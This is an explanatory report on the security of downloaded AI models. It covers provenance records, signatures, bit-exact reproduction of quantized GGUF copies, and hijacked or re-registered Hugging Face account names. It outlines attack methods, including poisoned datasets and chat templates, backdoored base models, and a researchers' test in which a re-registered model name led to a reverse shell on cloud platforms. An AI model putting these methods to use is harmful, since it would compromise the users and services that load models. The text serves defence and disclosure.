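In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, which makes popular YOLO image models and the software that runs them. Nesbitt (2026) recounts in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that the first malicious releases came out of the company's own automated release system, so they carried valid records of their origin. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a stolen access token, and those releases had no records. The records didn't stop the attack, because they accurately described a build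 that the attackers had corrupted, but they helped investigators trace where each release came from.

Researchers have built similar systems for training. Erfan and colleagues describe several, including AIBoMGen, which writes and signs a bill of materials while a model trains, and AICert, which uses security hardware to tie the training settings and dataset hashes to the finished model. Such a record could prove that a particular machine ran a particular script on particular files, but not that the files were harmless, because a poisoned dataset has a valid hash like any other. It also wouldn't cover anything from before recording began, including any backdoor already in a base model that someone else trained. Sigstore's announcement lists trusted records of machine-learning workflows as a future step.

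Software developers can do a stronger check by building the program again and comparing the results. Debian, a version of Linux, can now reproduce over 96% of its packages byte for byte. Almost nobody could afford to retrain a large model as a check, but repeating its quantization takes little compute.

### Compressed and uncensored copies

Most people who run models at home use a quantized GGUF copy, often made by someone other than the developer. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that the developer's signature can't be used to verify that copy, because quantizing changes nearly every byte.

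One study checked the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, excluding two without a suitable file, for the information an outsider would need to rebuild one of the published files exactly. None of the 198 had all of it, mainly because GGUF has no field for the software version and computer that produced the file. The raw material was often available, since 148 had public original weights and any extra data used in quantizing.

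Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories by one publisher. Using only what the repositories' pages disclosed, they reproduced one. When they also specified how the software had rounded certain calculations and which number format the publisher had chosen for each table of weights, they reproduced seven of the eight, bit for bit, on an ordinary x86 processor. The zero out of 198 therefore reflects poor record-keeping more than quantization itself, and publishers could fix most of the problem by recording a few settings.

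One input was harder to reproduce. Many publishers first run the model on sample text to see which weights matter most. Liu and Tsai repeated this step with the same text, but none of their 186 sets of values exactly matched the published ones. Using their values changed 141 of the model's 335 tables. Publishers would have to release their values with the model for others to reproduce it exactly.

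Exact matching matters because honest copies made on different computers can differ slightly, and tampering can hide among the differences. Liu and Tsai tried a statistical test, but it couldn't reliably detect scattered changes to up to about 0.2% of the weights, or 14 million weights in a 7-billion-weight model. It also missed a targeted change to the table that turns text into numbers. For most formats, a single setting in the quantizing software made the results identical on both kinds of computer they tested, with no measurable loss of quality. The software doesn't use this setting by default.

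Rebuilding the weights would not have exposed the malicious GGUF models of November 2026. Liu and Tsai's method compares the weights but takes the chat template unchanged from the published file, so it would miss a poisoned template. It would also miss a program placed after the last array, unless the checker also compared the length or hash of the whole file.

The person who quantized the model could sign the copy, but a dishonest one could also validly sign a tampered copy. "Uncensored" versions are even harder to check because their makers change the weights on purpose, so they can't match the original exactly. If the uploader is anonymous, a signature shows only that the same unknown person made two files. This is somewhat useful when the uploader has years of good releases, but it would have been no use with the GGUF trojan, whose publisher's account was four days old when the attack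 began.

### Stolen accounts and borrowed names

An attacker who steals the password to a well-known lab's account could upload an altered model under the lab's name. Users who pinned an earlier version are safe, and so are users whose software requires the lab's signature, if the lab signs with something the attacker doesn't have. But the attacker can upload the model without a signature, and most users would notice nothing odd because most models have none.

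Automatic signing by the hub makes a stolen account more dangerous. In the Kaggle prototype, the hub signs each upload with the identity of the account that made it, so a thief who controls the account also gets a valid signature. Nesbitt describes the same weakness in software registries that sign whatever an account uploads. Hub signing protects against tampering after the upload, while a signature made during training also protects the upload itself. Hub signing is more likely to spread, however, because it is more convenient.

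A lookalike name, as in the fake OpenAI repository, can also defeat a signature, because an impostor can sign a fake model under their own identity. Sigstore's checking tool therefore requires the user to enter the identity they expect. This works if the user gets the identity from the real company, but the check will also succeed if they copy the impostor's identity from instructions on the fake page. The OpenSSF case study says that signing ends the guesswork about whether a model came from Meta or a "spoofed account", but this is true only if the user, or the hub on the user's behalf, already knows which identity is Meta's.

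A model's name can also pass to a new owner. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that when an organisation deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the name and upload new models under the old addresses. Programs that load a model by name would then fetch the new owner's version. A less obvious case is when a company moves its models to a new account and then deletes the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests to the new address, so existing code keeps working and users have no reason to update it. If an attacker registers the old name, the redirection stops and the same requests fetch the attacker's model.

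Saraf and Balassiano of Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research arm, tested whether an attacker could register an abandoned account name and get a malicious model deployed under it on two large cloud services. Google's Vertex AI still listed models as verified for deployment whose owners had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model that opened a reverse shell. When Vertex AI deployed it, they gained access to the isolated container it ran in. The same approach worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They removed the malicious code afterwards. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could register.

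The researchers reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose owners have disappeared and blocks their deployment. When they published their findings in September 2025, they said the risk remained for anyone who loads models by name alone. They recommend pinning an exact version or keeping a private copy. Pinning should work well here because the attacker's new repository wouldn't contain the pinned version, so loading would fail.

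A signature would also catch the switch if users' software expected the original owner's identity, unless that identity were just the account name. In that case, whoever registered the name might get the identity too. Nesbitt reports that npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, had a similar problem because its publishing permissions depended on a source repository's name instead of its permanent ID number, and that npm has since tightened its rules. Hubs that sign on behalf of accounts should use an identifier that they never reissue.

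### Official guidance and law

Government agencies have recommended these checks for models since at least April 2024, when the US National Security Agency published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* with partner agencies in the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance, which is not binding, advises organisations to use digital signatures and checksums to check where each part of an AI system came from and whether it is intact.

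OWASP's 2025 list of the top ten risks for applications that use language models includes the supply chain. It notes that published models come with no strong assurance of their origin, and recommends using models from verifiable sources and checking signatures and file hashes. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists signing and the verification of model files as defences.

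The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for products with digital parts, is binding but less specific. It requires manufacturers to take due care with third-party components and to keep a machine-readable bill of materials covering at least the product's main components. A company that builds a downloaded model into a product would probably have to treat the model as one of those components, though the Act doesn't require the model to be signed. Under the text adopted in 2024, manufacturers must report exploited vulnerabilities from 11 September 2026 and meet most of the Act's other requirements from 11 December 2027.
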